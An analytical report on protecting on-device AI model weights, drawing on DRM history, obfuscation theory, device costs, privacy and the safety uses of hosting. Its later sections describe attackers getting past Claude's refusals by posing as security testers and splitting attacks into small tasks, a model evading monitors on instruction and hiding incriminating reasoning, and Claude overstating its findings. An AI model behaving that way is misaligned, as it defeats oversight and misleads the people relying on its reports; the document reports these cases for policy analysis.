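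Denuvo's owner, Irdeto, promised updates, and the publisher 2K reportedly began requiring some games, such as *NBA 2K26*, to check in online every 14 days (Blasting News, *Denuvo al tappeto*, 2026). VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) reports that Irdeto sued a cracker known as voices38 in September. Ten days later, Sobiraj (2026), in *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an*, reported that the group DenuvOwO, which had released many of the bypasses, was giving up because Irdeto was trying to identify voices38 through the courts. Legal pressure may therefore slow new cracks, but people who already have a cracked game can keep sharing it.

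Denuvo's history shows the risk of planning around an average delay before copy protection is cracked. One new technique cut that delay from months to hours, and it worked on both old and new games.

### The darknet argument

In 2002 four Microsoft engineers explained why this kept happening. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, use "darknet" to mean all the ways people share files without permission, from lending each other discs to file-sharing networks. Their argument has three assumptions:

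1. Some fraction of users will be able to get any widely distributed file in a form they can copy.
2. Users will copy a file if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link those users.

If all three hold, a protected file leaks and then reaches everyone who wants it. Freedom to Tinker (2002), a technology policy blog, called this "break once, infringe anywhere" and concluded that copy protection must be perfect to work.

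The paper itself qualifies the argument. Even sophisticated DRM would be useless if sharing were instantaneous and reached everyone, but even weak DRM would work very well if people could share only within small isolated groups, because each group would need its own expert to break it. In 2002 the situation was somewhere in between, since films were too large for most home connections. A model of one or two gigabytes is easy to share today, so for weights the uncertain assumption is the second one, that people will be interested in them.

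The paper's claim also covers only files that reach thousands or millions of practically anonymous people, not military or industrial secrets. It therefore clearly applies to a phone maker's on-device model, but not to a model that stays in its developer's data centre.

Biddle and colleagues call a protection system weak if an attack on one player works on every other player, as with CSS, and strong if each player needs a new attack. The distinction matters a lot to a studio with thousands of films, because a strong system makes pirates do more work for each one. But if a developer's phones all contain the same model, it matters much less, because the first successful attack exposes the only file.

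Their business advice has held up less well. They expected sellers to do better by competing with piracy on price and convenience, and thought a vendor would probably earn more from unprotected files than protected ones. Volckmann's results suggest otherwise for new games, although he measured only what cracks cost and didn't count the customers who stayed away because they disliked Denuvo.

### What the obfuscation theorem rules out

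Software-only protection depends on *obfuscation*, which means rewriting a program so that it still works but is very hard to understand. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues ask whether any method can do this perfectly for every program in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010), the full version of a 2001 paper.

An obfuscator $O$ turns a program $P$ into a new program $O(P)$ that computes the same function. The strict requirement is that $O(P)$ be a *virtual black box*, meaning that anything a person can efficiently work out from its code, they could also work out by giving $P$ inputs and reading its outputs. If a language model were obfuscated this way, someone with the obfuscated weights on their laptop could learn no more than a customer of the hosted service could.

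The paper proves that no obfuscator can do this for all programs. The idea behind the proof is that a person who has a program's code can give that code to another program as input. Choose two long secret random numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and define

$$C(x)=\begin{cases}\beta & \text{if } x=\alpha\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad D(P)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } P(\alpha)=\beta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

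Someone who can only query $C$ and $D$ will get 0 practically every time, because they have almost no chance of guessing $\alpha$. They can't tell $C$ from a program that always outputs 0. But someone who has the code of $C$, however scrambled, can give it to $D$ and get 1, which tells them apart in a way that no realistic number of queries could. The full result is much stronger. Assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, there are programs whose entire source code can be reconstructed from any working version, even though queries reveal essentially nothing about that code.

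The theorem also covers obfuscators that only approximately preserve what a program does. Under common assumptions, such as that factoring large numbers is hard, it extends to quite simple computations called constant-depth threshold circuits. These add up inputs and compare the total with a threshold, much like the units in a basic neural network, so the simplicity of a network's arithmetic doesn't by itself exempt it from the theorem.

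But the theorem does not show that anyone can recover the weights of a particular language model. Barak and colleagues describe their counterexamples as somewhat contrived and leave open whether useful kinds of programs can be hidden. They also propose weaker definitions of obfuscation that their proof doesn't rule out. Researchers have broken schemes for disguising weights, but those schemes failed because of flaws in their own designs.

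Even a perfect obfuscator would solve only part of a developer's problem, because anyone who has the obfuscated program $O(P)$ can copy it. They could post the model online for anyone to run, and the obfuscation would only stop people from reading its weights or fine-tuning them directly.

### Which protections carry over to weights

Online checks probably have the best record. 24tv.ua's *Легендарную защиту Denuvo окончательно сломали* (2026) reports that 52 Denuvo games were still uncracked at the end of March 2026, most of them sports and racing games that needed a constant connection to the developer's servers. The connection may matter more than Denuvo. An attacker can try to fake the permission if a server only gives permission to play, but would have to rebuild part of the game if the server runs that part. A developer could require a similar connection for an on-device model, but the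 model would then stop working offline.

Separate keys for each device help a service cut off a device that leaks, and they work well for live television. Biddle and colleagues note that a leaked key does more damage when more customers share it. They also describe pay-TV companies that changed their keys every few seconds, so a stolen key soon became useless. Changing keys protects a model much less, because its weights stay the same for months.

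Revoking keys protects future releases. This helps a studio with a new film every week and could help a developer that regularly ships new models, but it does nothing for a model that has already leaked. If the flaw is in a phone's hardware, the next model sent to that phone may leak too, unless the developer stops supporting the phone.

Protecting a product only while it is valuable could suit AI models well if small models catch up as fast as Hassabis expects. A game publisher can estimate from past sales how long a game will stay valuable, but for an AI developer, that period depends on when someone else releases an equally good model.

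### Where the comparison fails

In one respect, a model should be easier to protect than a film. A viewer can copy a film by recording the screen, even if nobody ever breaks the encryption, and in 2002 a television capture card cost about $100. A model's users receive only its answers, so in principle the weights never have to leave protected hardware. The closest equivalent to recording the screen is training another model on those answers, which produces a different and usually weaker model.

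A studio sells films, so a pirated copy may cost it a sale. Nobody buys Gemini Nano separately from a phone or browser, so a leaked copy may cost Google almost nothing. The commercial case for strong protection is therefore weaker for many small models than for a new game.

Comparing a dangerous model to a film or game understates how serious a leak would be. A pirated film does the same thing as the original, but someone who copies a model can fine-tune it to stop refusing harmful requests, and the people who then get hurt may have no connection to the developer. A publisher that loses 20% of one game's revenue can make it up on the next, so it can accept that protection sometimes fails. If a leaked model helps someone cause a disaster, sales of other products don't undo the harm. The model may also still be dangerous after it stops being worth selling.

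A film has to reach the viewer in full, but a hybrid AI product can keep its larger models on servers and put only a small one on the phone. Someone who breaks the phone's protection then gets only the small model. Streaming services use a limited version of this approach with Widevine's quality levels. Google could not make software-only protection reliable, so services send a lower-quality picture to devices that rely on it and reserve high definition for devices with better-protected hardware.

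## Speed, cost and memory: why developers run models on devices

Developers have practical reasons to put a model on a phone or laptop even if they expect its weights to leak. A local model works offline and answers without waiting for a network, and using it adds nothing to the developer's server bill or to the load on servers at busy times. It can also work without sending the user's text anywhere, which helps privacy. In *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM*, Chen and Iyengar (2025) describe the software that runs Gemini Nano on Google's products and say that offline use and the lack of a charge per request make local models practical for frequent jobs such as proofreading and summarizing.

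### Delay and offline use

A request to a hosted model has to travel to a data centre and wait for a free processor, and the answer has to travel back. A local model avoids all of that, but it usually runs on a much slower chip. Let $d$ be the delay from the network and the queue, $v$ the phone's writing speed in tokens per second, $s$ the server's speed, and $n$ the length of the answer in tokens. The phone finishes first if

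$$\frac{n}{v} < d + \frac{n}{s}$$

Suppose the phone generates 50 tokens a second, the server generates 150, and the delay is 0.3 seconds. The phone finishes first only for answers of up to about 22 tokens, or around 15 words. If a bad mobile connection raises the delay to two seconds, the phone finishes first for answers of up to 150 tokens. This example uses invented numbers and leaves out the time needed to read the prompt, which can be long on a phone if the prompt is a whole document. Still, local models seem to save the most time on very short answers. One of Google's examples is Smart Replies on the Pixel Watch, which suggests brief responses to messages.

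A local model isn't automatically fast, either. Chen and Iyengar call it a major technical challenge to produce the first token in under a second on many kinds of hardware and at the required quality.

Offline use is the one advantage of running a model on the device that servers cannot match. Dictation can continue during a flight, and a local feature keeps working if the developer's data centre fails.

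### The server bill

Suppose 100 million people each make 20 requests a day, and each request uses 1,000 tokens, counting both the prompt and the answer. That is 2 trillion tokens a day. At an assumed price of $0.10 per million tokens, a hosted model would cost $200,000 a day, or about $73 million a year:

$$\text{yearly cost} = \text{users} \times \text{daily requests} \times \text{tokens per request} \times \text{price per token} \times 365$$

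The total rises in proportion to each input. It would be $365 million at $0.50 per million tokens, or $730 million at the original price if each request used 10,000 tokens. A company with its own servers would probably pay less than the market price, which includes the provider's profit.

McCullough (2026), in *Gemma 4*, says that Gemini Nano was available on over 140 million devices by April 2026. If each device sent 20 such requests a day to a server, serving them at $0.10 per million tokens would cost about $102 million a year.

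The bill comes to only 73 cents per person a year, compared with the $1,199 starting price of an iPhone 18 Pro. The saving matters more for products that earn little or nothing from each user. The developer of an independent app with a million users would pay $730,000 a year for the same use per person, and most of those users may never pay. If the app uses the model that Apple or Google has already put on the phone, the developer pays nothing per request.

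Companies that distribute local models have to pay to deliver them. Chrome replaces the whole model at each update, so sending a 4 GB model to 100 million computers means moving 400 million gigabytes. At an assumed price of one cent per gigabyte, each update would cost $4 million. Monthly updates would cost $48 million a year, about two-thirds of the $73 million saving.

A developer also needs enough servers for the busiest hour, not just for average use. Two trillion tokens a day averages about 23 million tokens a second. If the busiest hour has three times that load, the developer has to own or rent servers for about 70 million tokens a second, and many will be idle at night. With a local model, each new user supplies their own processor, so a popular feature can't overload a data centre.

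Apple's product terms show that server capacity is a constraint. Apple (2026) says in its iPhone 18 Pro announcement that some features that rely on server models, including the new Siri and Image Playground, have daily limits. These limits can depend on how complex the request is and how busy the system is, and Apple plans to sell expanded access. Larger on-device models would let Apple move more of this work onto phones. MacRumors' *Apple Exploring Ways to Run Much Larger AI Models Directly on iPhones* (2026) lists lower server costs as one possible benefit of Apple's talks with PrismML, a startup that compresses models.

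### How fast a phone can write

Because an ordinary model reads all its weights for each token, memory speed limits how large a model a phone can usefully run. If the chip can read $B$ bytes per second and each token requires reading $R$ bytes, then

$$\text{tokens per second} \le \frac{B}{R}$$

Engineers call $B$ the *memory bandwidth*. MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro* (2026) lists 76.8 GB/s for the A19 Pro chip in the iPhone 17 Pro. Apple says the A20 Pro in the iPhone 18 Pro has 50% more, which would be about 115 GB/s. Apple hasn't published the exact number, but Notebookcheck's *Apple A20 Pro debuts with 7-core GPU, 32-core Neural Engine* notes that the increase fits leaks about a 96-bit memory connection instead of a 64-bit one.

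A *dense* model is one that uses all its weights for every token. The limits for dense models with 3 billion and 20 billion parameters are:

| Model | Data read per token | Limit on A19 Pro | Limit on A20 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, 4 bits each | 1.5 GB | 51 tokens/s | 77 tokens/s |
| 3 billion parameters, 2 bits each | 0.75 GB | 102 tokens/s | 154 tokens/s |
| 20 billion parameters, 4 bits each | 10 GB | 8 tokens/s | 12 tokens/s |
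| 20 billion parameters, 2 bits each | 5 GB | 15 tokens/s | 23 tokens/s |

An experiment by Awasthi and Awasthi supports the idea that memory bandwidth limits the speed of these models. They removed two of every four weights from most of a 1.5-billion-parameter model and wrote software that read only the remaining ones. On an M4 Mac, the model generated text 1.52 times as fast as it did with MLX, Apple's machine-learning software, and the gain was 97% of what the reduction in data allowed. Processing the prompt did not get faster, because the speed of that step depends on arithmetic rather than memory.

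Actual speeds are usually below the limit because the chip doesn't reach its full rated bandwidth, has to read stored information about the conversation as well as the weights, and may slow down when it gets hot. However, *speculative decoding* can exceed the figures in the table. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks them together, so reading the main model's weights once can produce several tokens.

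A server can also use each reading of the weights to generate the next token for many users at once, while a phone usually reads them for one person. Local inference therefore tends to use hardware less efficiently than a busy server does, but the user has already paid for the device.

A dense 20-billion-parameter model running at eight tokens a second might just be usable for chat, since that is about as fast as most people read. It would be annoyingly slow for rewriting a long email. Memory is a bigger problem than speed. At 4 bits per weight, the model would take up 10 GB of the iPhone 17 Pro's 12 GB, leaving very little for the operating system and apps. In its phone benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *Consumer Inference Systems* counts a model as small if it fits in 8 GB, including memory for a conversation of about 8,000 tokens.

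Leading hosted models are probably far larger, though their developers rarely publish the sizes. A dense model with 400 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each would take up 200 GB, almost seventeen times the iPhone's memory. Even if the model fit, the A20 Pro could generate only about one token every two seconds.

TweakTown's *The iPhone 17 Pro can run a 400B parameter Large Language Model* describes a way around the memory limit. A developer ran Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a model with 397 billion parameters, on the phone by leaving most of its weights in storage and reading them when needed. This was possible because the model uses only 17 billion parameters for each token. But it took almost 50 seconds to produce the first token and then generated 0.6 tokens a second, so a 100-token answer would take more than three and a half minutes.

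Hardware limits already keep the largest models off phones, whether or not developers worry about leaks. These limits are less effective at keeping out mid-sized models. MacRumors, citing The Information, reports that PrismML has compressed a 27-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 to run on an iPhone 17 Pro with all its parameters active. To fit in the phone's 12 GB of memory, the weights must average less than about 3.6 bits each. If they took up 2 bits each, the phone could generate at most 11 tokens a second without speculative decoding.

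The limit also restricts only a model's size, and small models keep getting more capable. It doesn't contain a leaked model either, because someone who copies the weights from a phone can run them on a much faster computer.

### Apple's 20-billion-parameter model

Apple's AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion parameters, but the device doesn't have to read all of them for each token. The model resembles a *mixture of experts*, which splits many of its weights into groups called experts and uses only some of them at a time. Most such models choose new experts for every token. This is fast if all the experts are in working memory (DRAM). If they are in flash storage, where a phone keeps its apps and photos, the device may have to fetch a lot of data before it can generate the next token.

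Shams (2026), in *Paging the Experts*, measured the overhead of this on an iPhone 17 Pro Max, using a version of Qwen 3.6 with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active per token. The model has 40 layers with 256 experts each and uses eight experts per layer for each token. Each token therefore uses 320 experts of about 1.7 MiB each, and if none are already in memory, the phone has to load 540 MiB of data per token.

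His program keeps some recently used experts in memory to avoid fetching them again. This didn't help at all when it had 512 MiB for them and discarded whichever had gone unused longest, because there was room for only 303 experts and the model used at least 312 others before it needed the same one again. With 576 MiB, the program found about 39% of the experts it needed already in memory.

In his short tests, the phone generated roughly 2 to 3 tokens a second. In longer ones, it took between four and a half and just over five minutes to generate 512 tokens. With all the weights in memory, the limit for 3 billion active parameters at 4 bits would have been about 51 tokens a second. Better software could probably narrow the gap, but reaching 50 tokens a second while fetching 540 MiB from storage for each token would require a read speed of about 28 GB/s. TweakTown reports a storage speed of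 17.5 GB/s for an M3 Max MacBook, a much larger machine.

Apple avoids most of this traffic by choosing experts for a whole prompt instead of for each token. The model handles a request in five steps:

1. The device keeps all 20 billion parameters in flash storage. A large share of the active weights belong to shared experts, which every request uses.
2. The feature making the request determines how many parameters will be active, from 1 billion to 4 billion. Apple's tests of dictation and spoken voices used 1 billion.
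3. A small dense block processes the prompt and selects a fixed set of additional experts that suit it.
4. The device copies those experts into DRAM and combines them with the shared ones. The result is an ordinary dense model, much smaller than the full one.
5. This smaller model writes the answer. The device occasionally selects experts again as the answer gets longer.

Apple calls the underlying technique Instruction-Following Pruning, because the instruction determines which parts of the model the device leaves out.

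Apple doesn't say how often the model selects new experts, but Simon (2026), in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, estimates that a Mac does so about every 32 tokens. He also found that the file holding the 20 billion parameters takes up 4.95 GB, or about 2 bits per parameter. At that size, four billion active parameters would take up 1 GB. Even if the device replaced all of them at each selection, it would fetch only about 31 MB per token from flash, compared with up to 540 MiB in Shams's experiment. The real amount should be lower because the shared experts don't change.

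The design also raises the limit that memory bandwidth sets on generation speed. An A19 Pro reading 1 GB per token could generate up to about 77 tokens a second, five times the limit for a dense 20-billion-parameter model at the same precision.

But only part of the model's knowledge is available for a given answer, so it won't necessarily be as good as a dense model of the same size. Apple reports that human graders preferred its new dictation 44.7% of the time and the previous system's 17.6% of the time. The Next Web's *Apple’s real AI story isn’t Siri* notes that Apple's quality figures come from its own evaluations. Simon found that the model came last of four on math problems, and Apple's developer guide advises against using its on-device model for basic math, code or logical reasoning.

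### Memory, power and battery

Simon published his measurements in October 2026. He ran the model on a MacBook Pro with an M3 Max chip and 48 GB of memory, and observed it with standard system tools, without opening its files. Two seconds after a long request, Core Advanced and its safety models together held 2.0 GiB of memory, including 0.7 GiB for the safety models. An open model of similar size, built in the usual way, held about 15 GiB.

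The chip's Neural Engine, which handles AI arithmetic, drew 4.2 watts while the model processed a prompt and 3.8 watts while it generated a response. On 20 math problems, Core Advanced used about a third as much energy as the most efficient open model Simon tried. But it also did worst on the math, and much of the energy saving is lost if the user has to ask again after a wrong answer.

These are one person's measurements on a laptop, and a phone has a different chip and can shed much less heat. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, the August 2026 survey, claims that no practical mixture-of-experts design yet exists for a mobile device with about 10 watts and 8 GB. The measurements give some reason to doubt that, because Core Advanced used well under half that much power and memory on the Mac. But so far Apple ships it on phones with 12 GB, according to MacStories.

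Occasional use, such as a few proofreading requests, probably has little effect on a phone's battery. The iPhone 17 Pro's battery holds about 16 watt-hours. If its chip also drew 3.8 watts, a ten-second answer would use about 0.07% of a full charge, and 20 of them would use 1.3%. Generating text continuously would drain the battery in a little over four hours, not counting the screen's power use, so a local assistant that works in the background all day could be a nuisance.

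McCullough, a vice president at Google, wrote in April that Gemini Nano 4 was up to four times faster than the previous version and used up to 60% less battery. If both figures applied to the same task, the phone would finish in a quarter of the time using 40% of the energy. It would draw 1.6 times as much power on average while working, but use less energy overall because it finished sooner. However, both figures are best cases and may come from different tasks, and Google published them months before it listed the first phones for the model.

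### What users pay

Local models move some of the developer's costs to its users. Electricity adds little. At 3.8 watts, 20 ten-second answers a day would use less than 0.1 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs a cent or two in most places. Storage, memory and new hardware cost far more. Core Advanced takes up about 2% of the storage on a 256 GB iPhone, and people whose phones can't run it have to buy another phone or do without the features that depend on it.

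Developers save space by sharing one model among many features. Chen and Iyengar say that putting separate multi-billion-parameter models for summarizing and chatting on the same device would be impractical. Google's software instead loads one model and adds a small set of LoRA weights for each feature.

Users also pay for the data that downloads use, sometimes without knowing it. A 4 GB file could use up much of the monthly allowance on a limited data plan, and it takes about 27 minutes to download at 20 megabits per second.

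This became a public dispute in May 2026, over a 4 GB Gemini Nano file that The Verge reported Chrome had put on people's computers. Chrome downloads the file, called weights.bin, by default on desktop computers. Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026) describes online rumours that it was a virus or spyware. Google's developer documentation had described the download in 2025, but someone browsing the web would have had little reason to read it.

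Google replied that it had offered the model in Chrome since 2024 and that the model powers scam detection and tools for web developers without sending data to the cloud. It said Chrome removes the model if the computer runs low on resources. Google also said it had begun rolling out a setting in February that removes the model and stops further downloads. Android Authority's writer could not find the setting in Chrome on a Mac.

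Google's reply explained what the file does and how to delete it, but the complaint was largely about consent. Chrome could reasonably download a scam detector by default, since the people who most need one may never think to turn it on. That justification is weaker for a model that also writes text for any website that requests it, and Chrome could have shown the file's size and asked before downloading it.

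Apple has had a similar problem on the Mac. In macOS 27, it removed the switch that turned off all of Apple Intelligence. MacRumors reported that by October people were using an open-source tool called RemoveMacAI to delete Apple's models, stop them from downloading again, and free more than 12 GB of storage.

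## Privacy of local models and the safety uses of central hosting

A local model uses its owner's storage and battery power, but it lets them keep prompts on their own machine. If a prompt never leaves the device, the model's developer can't log it, lose it in a breach, train on it or hand it to a court, so users don't have to trust a privacy policy. Hosting lets the developer see what people do with a model and stop misuse. These benefits conflict because an investigator looking for a spy needs the same kind of records that a privacy-minded user wants deleted.

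### ChatGPT's logs in court

The New York Times and other news organizations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and want ChatGPT conversations as evidence. OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymize the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May, OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would do so without a court order. Wang then directed it to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law might require it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

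OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider and then asked District Judge Sidney Stein to overrule her. Both refused, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team users, along with most businesses that used OpenAI's models through its API (the interface for other companies' software). It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu.

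OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement that the court approved two weeks later. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan report in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* that the agreement required OpenAI to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and to keep preserving logs from certain listed accounts. In October 2025, OpenAI said that it was still storing data from April to September of that year and that only a small legal and security team could see it. Chats that users deleted that summer may therefore still be on OpenAI's servers.

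The parties also disputed access to the tens of billions of logs that OpenAI keeps in the ordinary course of business. The plaintiffs first wanted 120 million of them, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million with identifying details removed, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026). OpenAI later proposed to search that sample and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and Stein upheld her decision on January 5, 2026. He noted that users had voluntarily shared their conversations with OpenAI and accepted that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order adequately protected their privacy.

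If OpenAI had 20 billion logs and the sample was random, each conversation had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in the sample. The plaintiffs would then have had about a 39% chance of receiving at least one conversation from someone who had 500. Removing names helps, but people often tell a chatbot enough about their lives for a reader to guess who they are.

In March, Wang also ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it added a filter against reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). In July, the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI had made billions of conversations unsearchable by deleting or compressing them. In early November, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on the copyright claims themselves, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included,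 against New York Times* (2026).

If those users had run a local model, OpenAI would have had no logs to preserve or produce. OpenAI says the order also did not affect businesses that use its hosted models under a "zero data retention" agreement, because the company never stores their prompts or answers. Those businesses have to trust OpenAI to keep the agreement, and ordinary ChatGPT users don't have one.

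Two other rulings from 2026 suggest why a lawyer or inventor might prefer a local model. Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI* describes a woman who claimed that OpenAI had taken trade secrets she developed with its public AI tool. She lost because using the tool meant voluntarily sharing her ideas with a company that had no duty to keep them confidential. In *United States v. Heppner*, another judge held that attorney-client privilege did not protect documents a criminal defendant had made with a public AI tool, partly because the tool's privacy policy let its provider collect and use what people typed. Neither reason would apply to a model running entirely on the user's laptop, though a court might still deny privilege solely because the user was talking to software and not a lawyer.

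Nixon, Wright and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic coding without the cloud* that researchers who work with health records or personal survey data usually cannot lawfully send them to outside services, including ordinary hosted models. They tested whether open-weight models on consumer hardware could prepare such data. They set 20 tasks from a British study that has followed people from age 14 to 32, ran each task three times, and compared the results with datasets that human researchers had prepared. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, fully completed 75% of the tasks and got an average of 87.9% of the variables in each task right. It needs a graphics card with 24 GB of memory or a Mac with at least 32 GB, which a university can easily buy. Instead of running a local model, researchers can also show a hosted model only the names and labels of the variables, or use a server that their institution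 has approved.

### Where local privacy stops

A court can still order a laptop's owner to hand over files, including any chat history that the app running the model has saved. The app may also sync that history to its publisher's server or include it in a cloud backup. A website that calls Gemini Nano in Chrome supplies the prompt and receives the answer, so it can send both to its own servers even though the model ran locally.

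Operating systems commonly send their makers crash reports and usage statistics, known as telemetry. These don't have to include prompts, but most users have no practical way to check whether they do. Hybrid products also send some prompts to the cloud.

Malware can read what a device stores. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes GTG-20006, a group it links to Russian state espionage. The group had malware for Windows, Android and iPhones, including tools that stole passwords saved in browsers and blocked security updates. It tried to deliver some of this malware to hotel guests through the hotels' Wi-Fi. It also linked its own browsers to victims' WhatsApp accounts and copied their conversations in bulk. WhatsApp's encryption between devices doesn't protect someone whose attacker controls a linked device. Anthropic does not report that the group stole prompts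 to local models, but malware that can read a person's other files could probably read those too.

An attacker usually has to break into personal devices one at a time, while a breach at a hosting company could expose millions of people's conversations. Local storage therefore protects better against mass exposure than against an intelligence service targeting a particular person. That person's conversations might be safer with a company that has a security team than on an old, unpatched laptop.

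### What a host can detect

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group it named GTG-1002 was using its programming tool, Claude Code, for espionage. It concluded that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as when to start exploiting a flaw and which data to take.

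The operators got past Claude's refusals by claiming to work for security firms that were testing defences. Their software also split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Anthropic eventually detected the campaign because the activity was sustained, with thousands of requests at its peak, several per second. Over the next ten days, it banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. It later improved its classifiers (programs that flag suspicious text) and began developing earlier warnings for autonomous attacks.

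Refusals trained into a model depend on the contents of a single conversation. A host can also compare conversations and notice when many requests that look harmless individually are parts of a break-in. If GTG-1002 had run an equally capable model on its own computers, only the victims would have been in a position to notice the attack.

This is Anthropic's account of its own success, and it leaves out the evidence outsiders would need to check it. It also includes less flattering facts about Claude, which often overstated its findings and sometimes invented credentials that didn't work.

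Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It found them through automated safeguards and human investigations, then used the results to update its detection systems. Anthropic banned more accounts than this, but included only those with enough detail for a thorough assessment. A ban does not stop someone from opening another account, but it interrupts their work and gives the host a pattern to look for.

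### Vetted access to GPT-6 Astra

A host can also let different users access different abilities of the same model. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test, it broke out of a web browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer.

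OpenAI planned to offer Astra to paying ChatGPT users and API developers but restricted its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the group includes the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, though OpenAI would not name the companies. OpenAI planned to give more defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Dataconomy (2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier limited its Mythos model to around 50 organizations, while OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.5-Cyber more widely to vetted users.

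Everyone else gets Astra with several restrictions. OpenAI trained it to refuse harmful cyber requests, added classifiers that check for misuse, and made it refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that seem risky. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

If the other 8.5% were the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and attempts were independent, someone who tried 20 times would have about an 83% chance of at least one success. This estimate is crude because the figure comes from a fixed set of test prompts and measures only refusals, but it shows why the remaining layers matter. OpenAI can see repeated attempts, tighten the limits on that account, and fix a newly discovered jailbreak for everyone, while the owner of a local model can avoid all three measures.

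OpenAI also watches for harmful actions that no user asked for. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company monitors all external use in which Astra operates tools, and *Path to Astra* describes classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. ChatGPT may ask the user to review the action before continuing, while a task running through the API stops. In tests, Astra sometimes evaded these monitors when OpenAI told it to. Astra is also less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning.

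If the restrictions prove inadequate, OpenAI can tighten them or switch the model off. Withdrawing Astra would be expensive once customers had built products on it, but still possible.

### Monitoring as surveillance

To catch a group like GTG-1002, a host has to examine what its customers do, and most of them have done nothing wrong. Suppose a host checks 10 million conversations, 100 of which involve serious misuse. A classifier that catches 99% of the misuse and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the innocent conversations will flag 99 harmful conversations and about 10,000 innocent ones. About 99% of the flagged conversations are then innocent, so if employees review them, they will mostly read the private text of innocent customers.

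The privacy of hosted conversations also depends on who reads them. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users allege that workers at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent.

False alarms also interrupt people's work. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some that don't seem related to cybersecurity, and that it expects more disruption at launch than it eventually wants. Some of those affected will be defenders trying to fix their own systems, who also have good reason to keep details of an unpatched flaw out of another company's logs.

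A host can reduce the intrusion by running automatic checks and storing nothing, but then it has less evidence for later investigations. Anthropic needed ten days to establish the extent of the GTG-1002 campaign, and doing so would have been much harder without records of earlier requests. Apple's Private Cloud Compute raises the same problem.

### Misuse that hosting does not stop

GTG-1002 had already broken into several organizations by the time Anthropic shut it down. A year later, in September 2026, Anthropic reported many more operations that had used Claude, including one by GTG-20006 that automatically rebuilt its malware whenever security software detected it. In another case, criminals stole the API key that let a company's software use a hosted model, and attacked other organizations with it for about three weeks. Stolen keys weaken both vetting and bans, because the requests seem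 to come from a legitimate customer.

Anthropic found no malicious use of its Fable or Mythos models in the period that report covers, apart from one case of illicit distillation. It credits safeguards that greatly reduce Mythos's ability to do harmful cyber tasks. Limited access to Mythos may also have helped, and some misuse may have gone undetected. The result is still encouraging for vetted access, since the documented attackers used the weaker models that were easier to get.

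Banning attackers also helps less if they can move to another model. Anthropic sees only how people use Claude, so it can't tell whether a banned group has given up or switched to a competitor's model or an open-weight one.

None of these measures works on a local model that its user has altered. A user who fine-tunes away the refusals has no account to ban, can ignore updates, and can remove any monitoring software that came with the model. A developer could make the model report suspicious prompts, but that would give up much of the privacy that justified running it locally, and a skilled user could block the reports.

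### Which models each argument fits

The privacy case is usually stronger for a phone-sized model. Google makes that case for Chrome's scam detection, and phone features often involve personal messages and photos. A small model also has fewer capabilities to misuse. In Nixon and colleagues' tests, Gemma 4 E4B, the open model behind the larger version of Gemini Nano 4, failed every task on every attempt and could not reliably write its answers in the format the testing software needed. An attack like GTG-1002's involves thousands of steps with software tools, so a model with that problem would be of little use for it. This evidence is only indirect, because the tests covered data preparation rather than hacking, and fine-tuning might fix the formatting. A small altered model could still write spam or romance-scam messages, which take much less skill.

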